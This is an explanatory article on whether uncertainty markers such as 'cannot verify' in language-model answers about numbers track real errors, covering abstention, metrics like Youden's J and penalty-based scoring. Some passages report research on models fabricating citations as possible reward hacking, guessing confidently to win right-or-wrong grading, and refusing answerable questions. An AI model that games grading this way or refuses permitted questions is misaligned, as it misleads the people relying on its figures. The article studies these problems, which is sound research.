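# "Cannot verify" markers in language-model answers and whether they track real uncertainty about a number

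## What a "cannot verify" marker is and what it can mean

When someone asks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a number, it usually gives one. Sometimes it writes "cannot verify", "unknown" or "insufficient evidence" beside the number or in place of it. A *marker* is an explicit label like these that presents a value as doubtful or unconfirmed. Readers may treat a marked number as probably wrong and an unmarked one as probably right, which is sensible only if the incorrect numbers are the ones that carry markers. Researchers have tested this mostly on short factual answers of every kind, including names, places and quantities, and much less often on numbers alone.

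Take a question with a published answer: how many staff members did CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have at the end of 2019? CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) puts the headcount at 2,660. A model could reply in at least five ways:

- "2,660." This is a bare figure, with no marker.
- "I think it was 2,660, but I'm not sure." This is a *hedge*: a value together with words of doubt.
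- "I cannot verify CERN's headcount for that year." This is an *abstention*: no value, and an open statement to that effect.
- "Between 2,500 and 2,800." This is a range.
- "Staff, 2019: unknown." This is an entry in a form that has a slot for the number.

The word "hedge" comes from linguistics, where George Lakoff used it in 1973 for expressions that make a concept fuzzier or less fuzzy. Fraser later tied it to how firmly a speaker stands behind a statement. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces both ideas. Both kinds of hedge appear beside numbers. "About 2,660" makes the number approximate, while "I think 2,660" gives an exact number with less commitment to it. If the true value were 2,655, most people would call the first reply right and the second one wrong.

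A range expresses doubt through its width rather than through words. Round numbers are harder to interpret. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use them when they lack the exact value, but also when nobody needs it. So "2,700" might be a faint signal of doubt or just rounding, and it is not explicit enough to count as a marker. Explicit words can be vague too. In the studies Ulmer and colleagues review, people used or understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

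Some markers are meant for software. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an "uncertain" tag in the middle of the reasoning, at a step that looks unreliable, and a confidence score after the final answer. A model's *stated confidence* is the probability of being right that it writes out. Because the tag applies to a step rather than the answer, a tagged chain of reasoning can still end in the right number. A finding about one form of marker may not hold for another. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that evaluations have generally looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation.

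The absence of a marker can also carry meaning. SDMX, a standard for exchanging statistical data, lets an agency attach a status code to each figure. Under SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), a figure without a code can default to "normal value", and users can then usually assume that the agency has enough confidence in it. No comparable rule covers an unmarked number in a chatbot's answer, such as "2,660".

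### Not knowing, not being able to check, and no such value

"I cannot verify CERN's headcount for 2019" could mean that training left the model with no dependable figure, so any number it gave would probably be wrong. It could also mean that the model has no search tool or document to check a figure against, although the figure it learned in training may be correct. If the year were one before CERN existed, the same wording could be a clumsy way of saying that there is no such figure.

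The SDMX list has separate codes for all three situations. "Low reliability" marks a figure of poor quality. "Unvalidated value" marks a figure that the agency passes on as received, without further evaluation. "Data cannot exist" marks a cell that nobody could ever fill. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), a code system for missing entries in medical data, makes a similar distinction. Its "unknown" implies that there should be a value, while "not applicable" means that there is no proper value to record. When a language model fills a field with "unknown", the word doesn't carry that implication unless the prompt defined it that way.

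Of the three meanings, only "not knowing" is a claim about the chance of error. Suppose a model without a search tool writes "2,660, though I can't check this", and the figure is correct. Anyone who scores the marker as a prediction of error will record a false alarm, even though the model was right that it couldn't check. The model could truthfully add the same marker to every figure it produced, so readers couldn't use it to decide which figures to distrust.

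The opposite failure occurs too: a right answer with no marker and no support. In an experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a model received a small table in which one field that mattered to the decision read "not supplied". The instructions stated that missing meant unknown, not false, and authorised one call that would fetch the value. A Qwen model gave a definite answer without making the call. Under one possible hidden value that answer was right and under another it was wrong, and the model had seen nothing to tell the two apart. (The task was to decide whether a candidate qualified, not to report a quantity.)

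"Insufficient evidence" is the marker most easily mistaken for a verdict on the number itself. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model check claims against documents, needed an explicit rule to prevent this. If the claim is that something dates from 1850 and the evidence gives 1920, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence doesn't give a date, the verdict is "insufficient", not "refuted". Without the rule, a naive judge confuses the two and overcounts false claims. A tag of "insufficient evidence" next to 2,660 therefore means only that the documents don't settle whether the number is right. Such tags may still be more common on wrong numbers, since obscure facts are plausibly both harder to look up and harder to learn in training, but that has to be measured and can't be inferred from the wording.

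"No such value exists" is a claim about the world. If it is true, there is no correct number to find, and any number the model gives would be wrong. Supporting this claim takes more evidence than people tend to think. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) sets a task in which a model may answer "certified negative" only if the evidence covers everything the question asks about. If a list is complete but for a different year, the model must answer "unknown". For example, CERN's table of staff by department at the end of 2019 can show that a department missing from it had no staff then, but not that it had none in 2015.

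A question is *answerable* if it has a checkable answer, whether or not the model knows it, and *unanswerable* if it has no answer, or none in the material supplied. "How many staff did CERN have at the end of 2019?" is answerable. "According to the attached memo, how many staff did CERN have?" is unanswerable if the memo leaves the figure out, even though the figure exists and the model may have learned it. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) faults existing refusal methods for not separating what one particular model doesn't know from what no model could know, which leads systems to refuse questions that do have answers.

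A model may also be unsure which number the question asks for. CERN's 2,660 staff members amount to 2,616.9 full-time equivalents. Adding fellows brings the total to 3,430, and adding everyone with an associated status, most of them visiting users of the laboratory, brings it to 17,663. A model could have all four figures right and still hedge, because "headcount" doesn't specify which one the questioner wants. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a single confidence score cannot convey this, and that a good hedge should distinguish "it depends on what you meant" from "I do not recall". Anyone testing markers on numbers has to specify the definition and the date first, or they will mistake a sensible hedge about an ambiguous question for needless doubt about the answer.

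### Abstention and refusal

Researchers use "abstention" more broadly than the list of five replies does. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as refusing to answer, but also includes hedging, such as expressing uncertainty or offering conflicting conclusions. The survey adopts five classes of wording from earlier work. A model may reply that it cannot assist, reject the question ("CERN did not exist in that year"), present several perspectives without preferring one, identify a risk and answer cautiously with a disclaimer, or give no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. "Cannot verify" fits most naturally in the last class, but it also appears as a disclaimer below a number, where it serves as a hedge.

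Wen and colleagues describe an awkward case they call partial abstention. Their example is "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". If that sentence ended with 2,660, the reply would contain a value that anyone could check, so when testing numbers it is better to class it as a hedge. Many studies detect abstentions by searching for key phrases, and a search for "can't answer" would count this reply as an abstention and discard the number.

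Wen and colleagues also define abstention formally, as a score from 0 (the system returns its answer) to 1 (full abstention). The score depends on whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response fit human values. If any of these three is zero, the system abstains fully. For intermediate values, the designer decides how to combine them. "No such value exists" corresponds to the term for answerability, and "I don't know" to the term for confidence. The definition has no separate term for lacking a source. The closest match is insufficient context, which the survey treats as a property of the question.

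A model asked how many people work at a secret military site might decline because it doesn't know or because it treats the figure as sensitive, which is a refusal based on human values. The wording could be identical in both cases. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories around this distinction. The "should not" categories cover privacy, legal compliance and dangerous information. The "cannot" categories cover missing skills, invalid premises and several kinds of missing information: events after the training data ends, things nobody knows, facts archived somewhere but absent from the training data, and material the user forgot to attach. Only the "cannot" categories bear on whether a number is right. The paper lets categories overlap because one request can fall under several.

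Knowledge refusals and safety refusals also overlap inside the models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, another for that of a real person whose number is private, and each had a harmless, answerable twin. In six small open models, they measured how the internal activations shifted between each refused prompt and its twin. At the layer of closest agreement, the shifts for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. The features that distinguish the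 two appeared mainly in the later layers. The prompts were not specifically about quantities, but the overlap is a reason not to assume that every "I can't provide that figure" reflects doubt about the figure.

### Following the error rate and following internal confidence

We can judge a marker by either of two standards. It follows the error rate if marked values are wrong more often than unmarked ones. It follows the model's *internal confidence* if it appears when confidence is low by some measure other than the model's own statements, such as token probabilities, activations, or how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question.

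Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the internal standard into a score. They ask the model the same question 20 more times and take its confidence to be the share of new answers that do not contradict the original. Then they estimate the answer's decisiveness: the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging by the wording alone. For an answer with a single claim,

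$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

If the model answers "2,660" and 8 of the 20 repeats give a different number, its confidence is 0.6. It scores 0.6 if it stated the figure flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, and a perfect 1 if it used a hedge that readers take to mean "60% likely". Both needless and missing hedges lower the score, which doesn't depend on whether CERN really had 2,660 staff.

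So a model can pass this test and fail the other. Suppose it answers 2,531, CERN's staff headcount at the end of 2015, all 21 times without a marker. The absence of a marker matches the model's internal confidence exactly, but the answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" in the 2026 paper. If a model makes many of them, its markers can match its internal confidence perfectly and still miss most of its errors.

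Hedges can also track errors without reflecting the model's internal state. The same paper warns that a model may learn a crude rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. If a model gets 80% of headcounts wrong for obscure organisations and 10% wrong for famous ones, and it hedges on all of the obscure ones and none of the famous ones, its hedges follow the error rate rather well. But it hedges in the same words on an obscure headcount that it would repeat 20 times out of 20 and on one that changes with every attempt, so the hedges don't reflect the model's internal state. They would still help a reader decide which figures to look up, but they could mislead on questions where the model is no more often wrong about rare things than about common ones.

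Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim for the internal standard because a model's confidence, unlike the truth about the world, can be read from the model itself. This is a fair argument about what training can achieve, but someone deciding whether to trust a number needs to know the error rate, and internal confidence is useful to them only as far as it predicts error.

A model's confidence may match its accuracy on average and still not help a reader judge an individual number. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches the share of answers it gets right, so about 45 in 100 answers given at 45% confidence should be right. A model that put 60% on every answer and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, with a well-calibrated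 score about as informative as those in published studies of factual questions. A quarter of the answers were wrong, and cutting that share to 5% by abstaining on the least confident answers meant losing 52% of the right ones, which hedging would have kept.

Neither test can be applied directly to abstentions, because they contain no value to check. Yona and colleagues excluded them from their 2024 scores. Abstentions made up about 1% of replies to a plain prompt and 10% when the prompt asked the model to express doubt. To test an abstention against error, a researcher has to make the model answer anyway and check this *forced guess*. In the CERN example, a guess of 2,660 would mean the model had withheld a right answer, and 2,531 a wrong one.

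## How to test whether a marker follows the error rate

A test needs questions with known answers and two facts about each reply: whether the value is right, and whether it carries a marker. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 numerical questions like the one about CERN's headcount. The model would get 40 of them wrong. It marks 30 of its figures, and 24 of those 30 are wrong. The replies then fall into four groups:

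| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Unmarked | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 6 correct answers with markers are false alarms, and each may lead someone to check a number needlessly. The 16 wrong answers without markers do more harm, because readers get no warning about them.

Hedges fit directly into this table because each contains a figure to check. An abstention belongs in the top row but in neither column, because it gives no figure to check. Leaving abstentions out would remove the replies the test is about, but counting each one as a caught error would credit a model with catching all its errors if it declined every question.

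*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by questioning the model in two stages. The model first either answers or replies "I don't know". After each "I don't know", the researchers prompt it again for a best guess and grade this forced guess as they would an answer, so every question has a response to check. They used short factual questions with verifiable answers, many about obscure people and things, but did not focus on numbers. The same method can be used for numbers, provided someone has decided how close a figure must be to count as right.

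### Capture, retention and J

Zong and colleagues treat an abstention as a prediction that the model's answer would be wrong. They score it as doctors score a diagnostic test, using arithmetic that also works for hedges.

The *error capture rate* is the share of wrong values that carry a marker. *Correct-answer retention* is the share of right values that the model gives without one. *Abstention informedness*, or J, adds the two and subtracts 1. In the example,

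$$\text{capture} = \frac{24}{40} = 0.60, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{54}{60} = 0.90, \qquad J = 0.60 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.50.$$

W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J also equals the share of wrong values that are marked minus the share of right values that are marked, here 60% minus 10%. It is 1 if the markers match the errors exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. A negative J means the model marks right values more often than wrong ones.

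A reader who sees only the replies will instead care about how often marked and unmarked figures are wrong. Of the 30 marked figures, 24 (80%) are wrong, compared with 16 of the 70 unmarked figures (23%). These markers are clearly worth reading, but a figure without one can still be wrong.

Now suppose the model places its 30 markers at random. On average, 12 land on wrong figures and 18 on right ones. Capture is 12/40, or 0.30, and retention is 42/60, or 0.70, so J is 0. The error rate is 40% among both marked and unmarked figures, so the markers don't help a reader tell which figures are more likely to be wrong. A capture rate means little without the retention rate, because even these random markers catch 12 errors.

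The error rate among the answers a model gives can mislead in the same way. When Zong and colleagues told a small Llama model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions. Just 12% of those answers were wrong, by far the lowest rate of any method they tried on that model, but J was 0.006 because the model had withheld nearly all its answers, both right and wrong.

A low J can mean that the markers are in the wrong places or that there are too few of them, and only the two separate rates show which. In the example, 30 markers can't cover 40 errors, so even perfect placement would give a capture rate and a J of 0.75. J also gives capture and retention equal weight, but someone checking drug doses would presumably accept many false alarms to avoid one unmarked error. Expressing that preference requires a scoring rule with penalties for wrong answers.

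A measured J also varies by chance. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions wrongly, the 95% interval around a J of 0.50 runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.67. A difference of 0.1 between two models' J values on such a test may be due to chance alone.

### Why a missing marker means less on hard questions

Suppose capture stays at 0.60 and retention at 0.90, but the questions are harder and the model would get 80 of 100 wrong. It marks 48 of the 80 wrong figures and 2 of the 20 right ones. Of the 50 unmarked figures, 32 are wrong, so an unmarked figure now has a 64% chance of being wrong, although J is still 0.50.

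The next table adds an easy set of questions, where the model gets only 10 of 100 wrong:

| Wrong answers per 100 | Marked figures | Wrong among marked | Unmarked figures | Wrong among unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 40% | 85 | 5% |
| 40 | 30 | 80% | 70 | 23% |
| 80 | 50 | 96% | 50 | 64% |

In general, if $e$ is the share of questions the model would get wrong, $c$ the capture rate and $r$ the retention rate, then

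$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r}.$$

Even a marked figure is more likely right than wrong on the easy set, and even an unmarked figure is more likely wrong than right on the hard set. A result such as "80% of marked figures were wrong" therefore can't be carried over from one set of questions to another, because it depends on how often the model is wrong on that set overall. In the same way, a positive medical test is more likely to be correct in a clinic full of sick people than in a healthy population.

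The error rate of unmarked answers is not enough to compare two models' markers, even on identical questions, because it also depends on how often each model is wrong. Zong and colleagues found that, with no instruction to abstain, three models gave wrong answers 44%, 53% and 68% of the time on the same material. Even if capture and retention were equal, the weakest model would have a higher error rate among its unmarked answers than the strongest.

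The arithmetic holds capture and retention fixed, but in a real model they may vary. The model might mark errors about famous organisations more reliably than errors about obscure ones, or the reverse. Filling in a separate table for each level of difficulty would show whether this happens, though each cell would have a smaller count.

### Problems with forced guesses

A forced guess is a proxy for an answer that the model did not give. It comes from a different prompt, which can produce a different answer.

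Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how much this matters, using 12 versions of small open models and 1,000 short factual questions, which again were not specifically numerical. Moon collected each model's guesses with a prompt that forbade abstaining, then asked the model in a fresh chat how likely each guess was to be true. Moon compared the model's own abstentions with a simple alternative, which was to abstain just as often but on the guesses the model had rated least likely to be true.

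On average, the models' own abstentions withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the alternative did. The difference shrank to about 1 when Moon kept only the questions where the guess matched the model's answer to a plain prompt. It grew to about 15 when Moon graded the answers the models actually gave instead of substituting the guesses. Depending on which figure is used, the models appear to have chosen their abstentions about as well as the alternative or much worse.

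Across the 12 versions, replacing the given answers with the guesses changed the mean score by at most 0.003, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Comparisons that depend on *which* questions a model gets right changed much more, and J is one of these comparisons.

The marker can also change between attempts. Moon had four models answer 100 questions five times each, with some randomness in the wording. OLMo 3 7B made the same choice between answering and abstaining all five times on only 45 questions, while the other three models did so on 67 to 82. A table based on one reply per question counts each question as either marked or unmarked, even though the model may mark it only some of the time. Repeating both the question and the forced guess would allow fractional entries, so a question that a model marks in three out of five replies would count as 0.6 marked.

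A model told never to abstain may still fail to give a guess. In another part of Moon's study, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 28 of 3,000 questions despite this instruction and hit the length limit on 432 more. Moon excluded both groups, about 15% of the questions. If the excluded questions are harder than the rest, a table of the remaining answers makes the model look more accurate than it is.

The timing of the request for a guess may matter too. In a preliminary experiment, Zong and colleagues asked for the "I don't know" and the best guess in a single prompt, which saves a second call. But the model then has advance notice that it can give an answer even if it abstains, which could lead it to abstain more often than it would in ordinary use.

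The same experiment graded answers with a program that removed punctuation and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. This is sensible for names, where a surname alone may be enough, but it can pass wrong numbers. Applied to CERN's 2,660, it would accept "266", "60" and even "6". A numerical test needs to compare values instead, counting an answer as right if it falls within a stated *tolerance range* around the true value. Widening that range counts more answers as right without any change in the model, so the researcher has to set it before looking at the markers.

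Forced guesses are also uninformative for questions that have no answer, because any guess is wrong by definition. Every abstention would then count as a captured error, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Recognising a marker in text

To sort replies into the rows of the table, someone has to decide which ones contain a marker. This can be hard because models don't always use standard phrases when they abstain.

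In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions using 245 Korean regional policy reports, often by giving a figure for a particular place and year. One question asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, which the reports do not contain. A system replied that the material did not state the specific figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies in 2019 and 2020. This reply contains both a marker and figures, but none of the figures answers the question.

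Khoeurn and colleagues sorted replies with a fixed rule. A reply of under 400 characters that contains the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" counts as a clean refusal. A longer reply with that phrase, or any reply with one of seven other phrases for missing evidence, counts as a hedge. Everything else counts as an answer. Their main system, which passes each question through five stages, produced nine hedges, one answer and no clean refusals in its first run on the ten unanswerable questions. So its abstention rate is 90% if hedges are treated as abstentions and zero if they are treated as answers.

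Like other keyword searches, this rule can miss a number. It would class "2,660, though this cannot be confirmed" as a clean refusal because the reply is short. It is safer to record separately whether the reply gives a value for the quantity in question and whether it contains a marker.

Human reviewers also gave 80 yes-or-no verdicts on whether replies to the unanswerable questions had declined to answer. The automatic judge, a language model that graded the answers, matched only 45 of these verdicts (56%), while the keyword rule matched 67. Khoeurn and colleagues did not use the automatic judge's verdicts for their refusal statistics.

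Even the 67 is weaker support than it looks. The verdicts covered two systems, one that always refused cleanly on these questions and one that never did, so the rule only had to tell the two systems apart. No human coder checked the harder distinction between a hedge and an answer. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard, since one reviewer took the item to ask whether refusing would be appropriate, not whether the reply had refused, and had to rate the ten unanswerable questions again.

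Moon ran a similar audit and got the opposite ranking. Two language models and a keyword rule each sorted replies into right, wrong and abstention. The keyword rule looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. Moon checked all three graders against 300 replies, which Moon had labelled without seeing which model or grader they came from. A Claude model was the second rater.

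| Share matching the audit labels | Main language-model grader | Second language-model grader | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 random replies | 97% | 95% | 84% |
| 60 replies on which the main grader and the rule disagreed | 87% | 83% | 10% |

The prompts probably explain why keyword matching did better than the language model in one study and worse in the other. Khoeurn and colleagues instructed their simpler system to refuse in one exact sentence, which a program can easily find. The prompts in Moon's audit specified when to abstain but not how to phrase it, and models in three of the four families almost never declared an abstention in the first sentence. The released SmolLM3 model abstained on 10% of the questions by the main grader's count, but on 0.1% by the keyword rule's.

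The language-model grader still isn't the right tool for studying markers, because its category for replies that don't attempt an answer can include replies with no explicit sign of doubt. In an extreme case, an unfinished version of SmolLM3 hit the length limit on 99% of its replies, and many of these cut-off replies counted as abstentions. Such replies contain neither a number nor a statement that the number is doubtful. They need their own category, or they will inflate the marked row.

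### When the checker's own label is "unverifiable"

Sometimes the marker comes from a second model that checks the first one's work. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a language model with web search to sort other models' citations into real, fabricated and unverifiable. A model that checks numbers online, rather than citations, would face the same obstacles.

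In one set of 6,852 citations, the judge labelled 188 unverifiable. In at least 45 of those cases, its reasoning recorded that it could not access the evidence, because a publisher's site or a cookie notice blocked it or the page would not load. The true number may be higher, since the count includes only recorded failures. The label therefore covered both citations that the evidence left undecided and citations that the judge could not examine. It was also more common for medical citations (3.6%) than for other academic ones (2.1%), which Naboulsi attributes to paywalls rather than the citations themselves. In a test of numerical markers, a judge could likewise label figures from paywalled yearbooks "unverifiable" whether or not they were right.

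The "unverifiable" label was also unstable. Naboulsi had the judge use the same prompts to recheck 250 citations that it had first checked during a period when it was searching less thoroughly. Of the 33 it had originally called unverifiable, only 5 kept the label. The judge relabeled 14 as real and 14 as fabricated. Of the other 217 verdicts, 203 stayed the same.

A high agreement rate with human labels can hide problems like these. Naboulsi's judge agreed with one human annotator on 96% of 50 citations, but 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that called every citation real would have scored 88%. In a later sample of 150 citations, with more fabrications and a stricter procedure, the judge scored 72%, while calling every citation real would have scored 55%. Agreement rates can mislead in the same way for markers, which are often rare. If a model marks 5% of its figures, a coder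 who misses every marker will still agree with a careful human on 95% of the figures.

If coding mistakes fall equally on right and wrong values, they shrink J by a predictable amount. Let $a$ be the share of real markers that the coder recognises and $b$ the share of unmarked replies that the coder takes for marked. Then

$$J_{\text{measured}} = (a - b)\,J_{\text{true}}.$$

Coding errors can make a model look worse at placing its markers than it is. If a coder recognised 80% of markers and mistakenly saw one in 5% of unmarked replies, the J of 0.50 from the worked example would be measured as 0.375.

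If coding mistakes are more common for right answers than for wrong ones, or the reverse, J can move in either direction and no simple correction exists. For instance, a judge given the correct answer might count "probably 2,531" as a warning because 2,531 is wrong, but not count "probably 2,660" because 2,660 is right. That would raise J even though the model's marking had not improved, so it is safer to code the markers before anyone grades the numbers.

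## How to score abstention against accuracy

J measures how well a model places its markers, regardless of how much it knows. A model that got only 5 of 100 headcounts right and marked exactly the other 95 would have a perfect J of 1, but few people would prefer it to one with 60 right answers and slightly misplaced markers. To compare models overall, researchers assign points to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These point values determine when a model gains by abstaining.

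The model in the earlier example would get 60 of 100 numbers right, and it marks 30 of its figures, 24 of which are wrong. If it withholds those 30, it gives 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Its *accuracy*, the share of all questions it answers correctly, drops from 60% to 54%, even though most readers would call the change an improvement because it removes 24 wrong figures and only 6 right ones.

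### Why right-or-wrong grading never rewards abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In its example, Model A signals its uncertainty correctly, and Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B's guesses can't lose points and some of them will be right, so B outscores A.

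The same researchers prove a general version in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention always earns 0. One of a finite number of plausible answers is correct, so at least one has a chance above zero of being right, and giving that answer has an expected score above 0. If a model could only narrow CERN's headcount to 1,000 equally likely numbers, guessing one would still earn 0.001 points on average, more than saying "I don't know".

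This proof is about scores. Kalai and colleagues add that developers choose data, designs and training methods based on the scores they produce, which pushes models towards guessing. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly. The incentive is common, though. Of ten influential evaluations they examined, only WildBench, which uses real user chats, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench's 10-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors. An otherwise decent reply with an invented number could therefore outscore an honest "I don't know".

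Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions of all kinds. Kalai and colleagues ran both models with a plain prompt and again with an instruction to make a best guess, because only right answers would earn credit:

| Share of questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
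| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the plain prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess instead of abstaining, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy with the plain prompt therefore came from abstaining more often.

Reporting calibration error alongside accuracy, as the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam does, doesn't solve this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always gave a wrong answer and stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error. A reader who ignored the confidence figures would still get only wrong numbers.

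### The threshold rule

The usual remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - (1-p)L$ points from giving it. Now choose a *threshold* $t$ between 0 and 1 and set the penalty to

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering then beats abstaining when

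$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold $t$. If its answer that CERN has 2,660 staff has a 60% chance of being right, it should answer at $t = 0.5$, where the penalty is 1 and the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, the expected score is $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which must be a slip, since that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Right-or-wrong grading is the special case $t = 0$.

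Papers write this rule on three different scales:

| Scale | Right | Abstention | Wrong | The same at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t/(1−t) | 1, 0, −3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Both outcomes weighted | 1−t | 0 | −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |

Multiplying the penalty scale by $1-t$ gives the weighted scale, and adding $t$ to that gives the credit scale. Neither step changes which reply has the highest expected score or which of two models comes out ahead, but the multiplication shrinks the differences between scores. When Moon compared two ways of deciding which questions small open models should answer, at $t = 0.9$, the difference was 0.006 on the credit scale and 0.063 on the penalty scale. The same result could therefore seem negligible or substantial, depending on which scale is reported.

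The table shows how the model from the running example scores on the penalty scale, per 100 questions. The last column shows the scores of a model that abstains on every question.

| Penalty | t | Answers all 100 | Withholds its 30 marked figures | Withholds 30 at random | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 | 42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 38 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −60 | 6 | −42 | 0 |
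| 9 | 0.9 | −300 | −90 | −210 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong figures, abstaining lowers the score even though these markers are good. With a penalty of 1 or more, withholding the marked figures raises it. At a penalty of 9, the model would score higher by withholding every figure, because 23% of its unmarked figures are wrong and giving them raises the score only if fewer than 10% are wrong.

A better score after a model starts abstaining is not evidence that it abstains on the right questions. In the column for random abstention, withholding 30 figures at a penalty of 3 improves the score from −60 to −42, because the model is right only 60% of the time and its average answer loses points at that penalty. J does distinguish informative markers from random ones, for which it is 0.

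Always abstaining is the natural baseline for the same reason. It takes no knowledge and always scores 0 on the penalty scale. A model that scores below 0 has answered too often for the penalty used. Moon found this for all 12 versions of small open models at $t = 0.75$, with scores from −0.23 to −1.08 per question. Some of them abstained on about 5% of the questions and others on well over half, so you can't tell from a negative score alone whether a model was reckless or mostly ignorant and not quite cautious enough.

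The rule doesn't set $t$. Kalai and colleagues note that the harm from an error depends on the use, and that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. For numbers, the direction of the error can matter too. Overstating the lift's capacity is worse than understating it, but a single penalty for wrong answers ignores the difference. The rule also has only three outcomes, so "Probably 2,531" would normally lose as many points as "2,531" if wrong, although the hedge gave the reader some warning. Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to such wording.

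### Four frontier models with the penalty stated

When only the grader knows the penalty, a model can't determine whether the situation calls for a best guess or caution. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026 they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, then among the most capable models. They again used SimpleQA, so the results are not specific to numbers.

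The experiment tested whether scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". Each cell in the table shows the mean score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| | Plain prompt, no penalty | Plain prompt, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
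|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a plain prompt and no penalty, the first column is ordinary accuracy, and the safeguard lowers it for all four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the safeguard reduces that share from 44% to 14%, a large gain in reliability, even though accuracy drops by 7 points.

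When the prompt states the rule, the safeguard raises the score in every case, partly because of the design. Abstaining has no benefit when there is no penalty, so for that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The second column shows that a penalty of 1 is enough to favour the safeguard even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Stating the rule allows a fair test of whether a model can adjust to the penalty.

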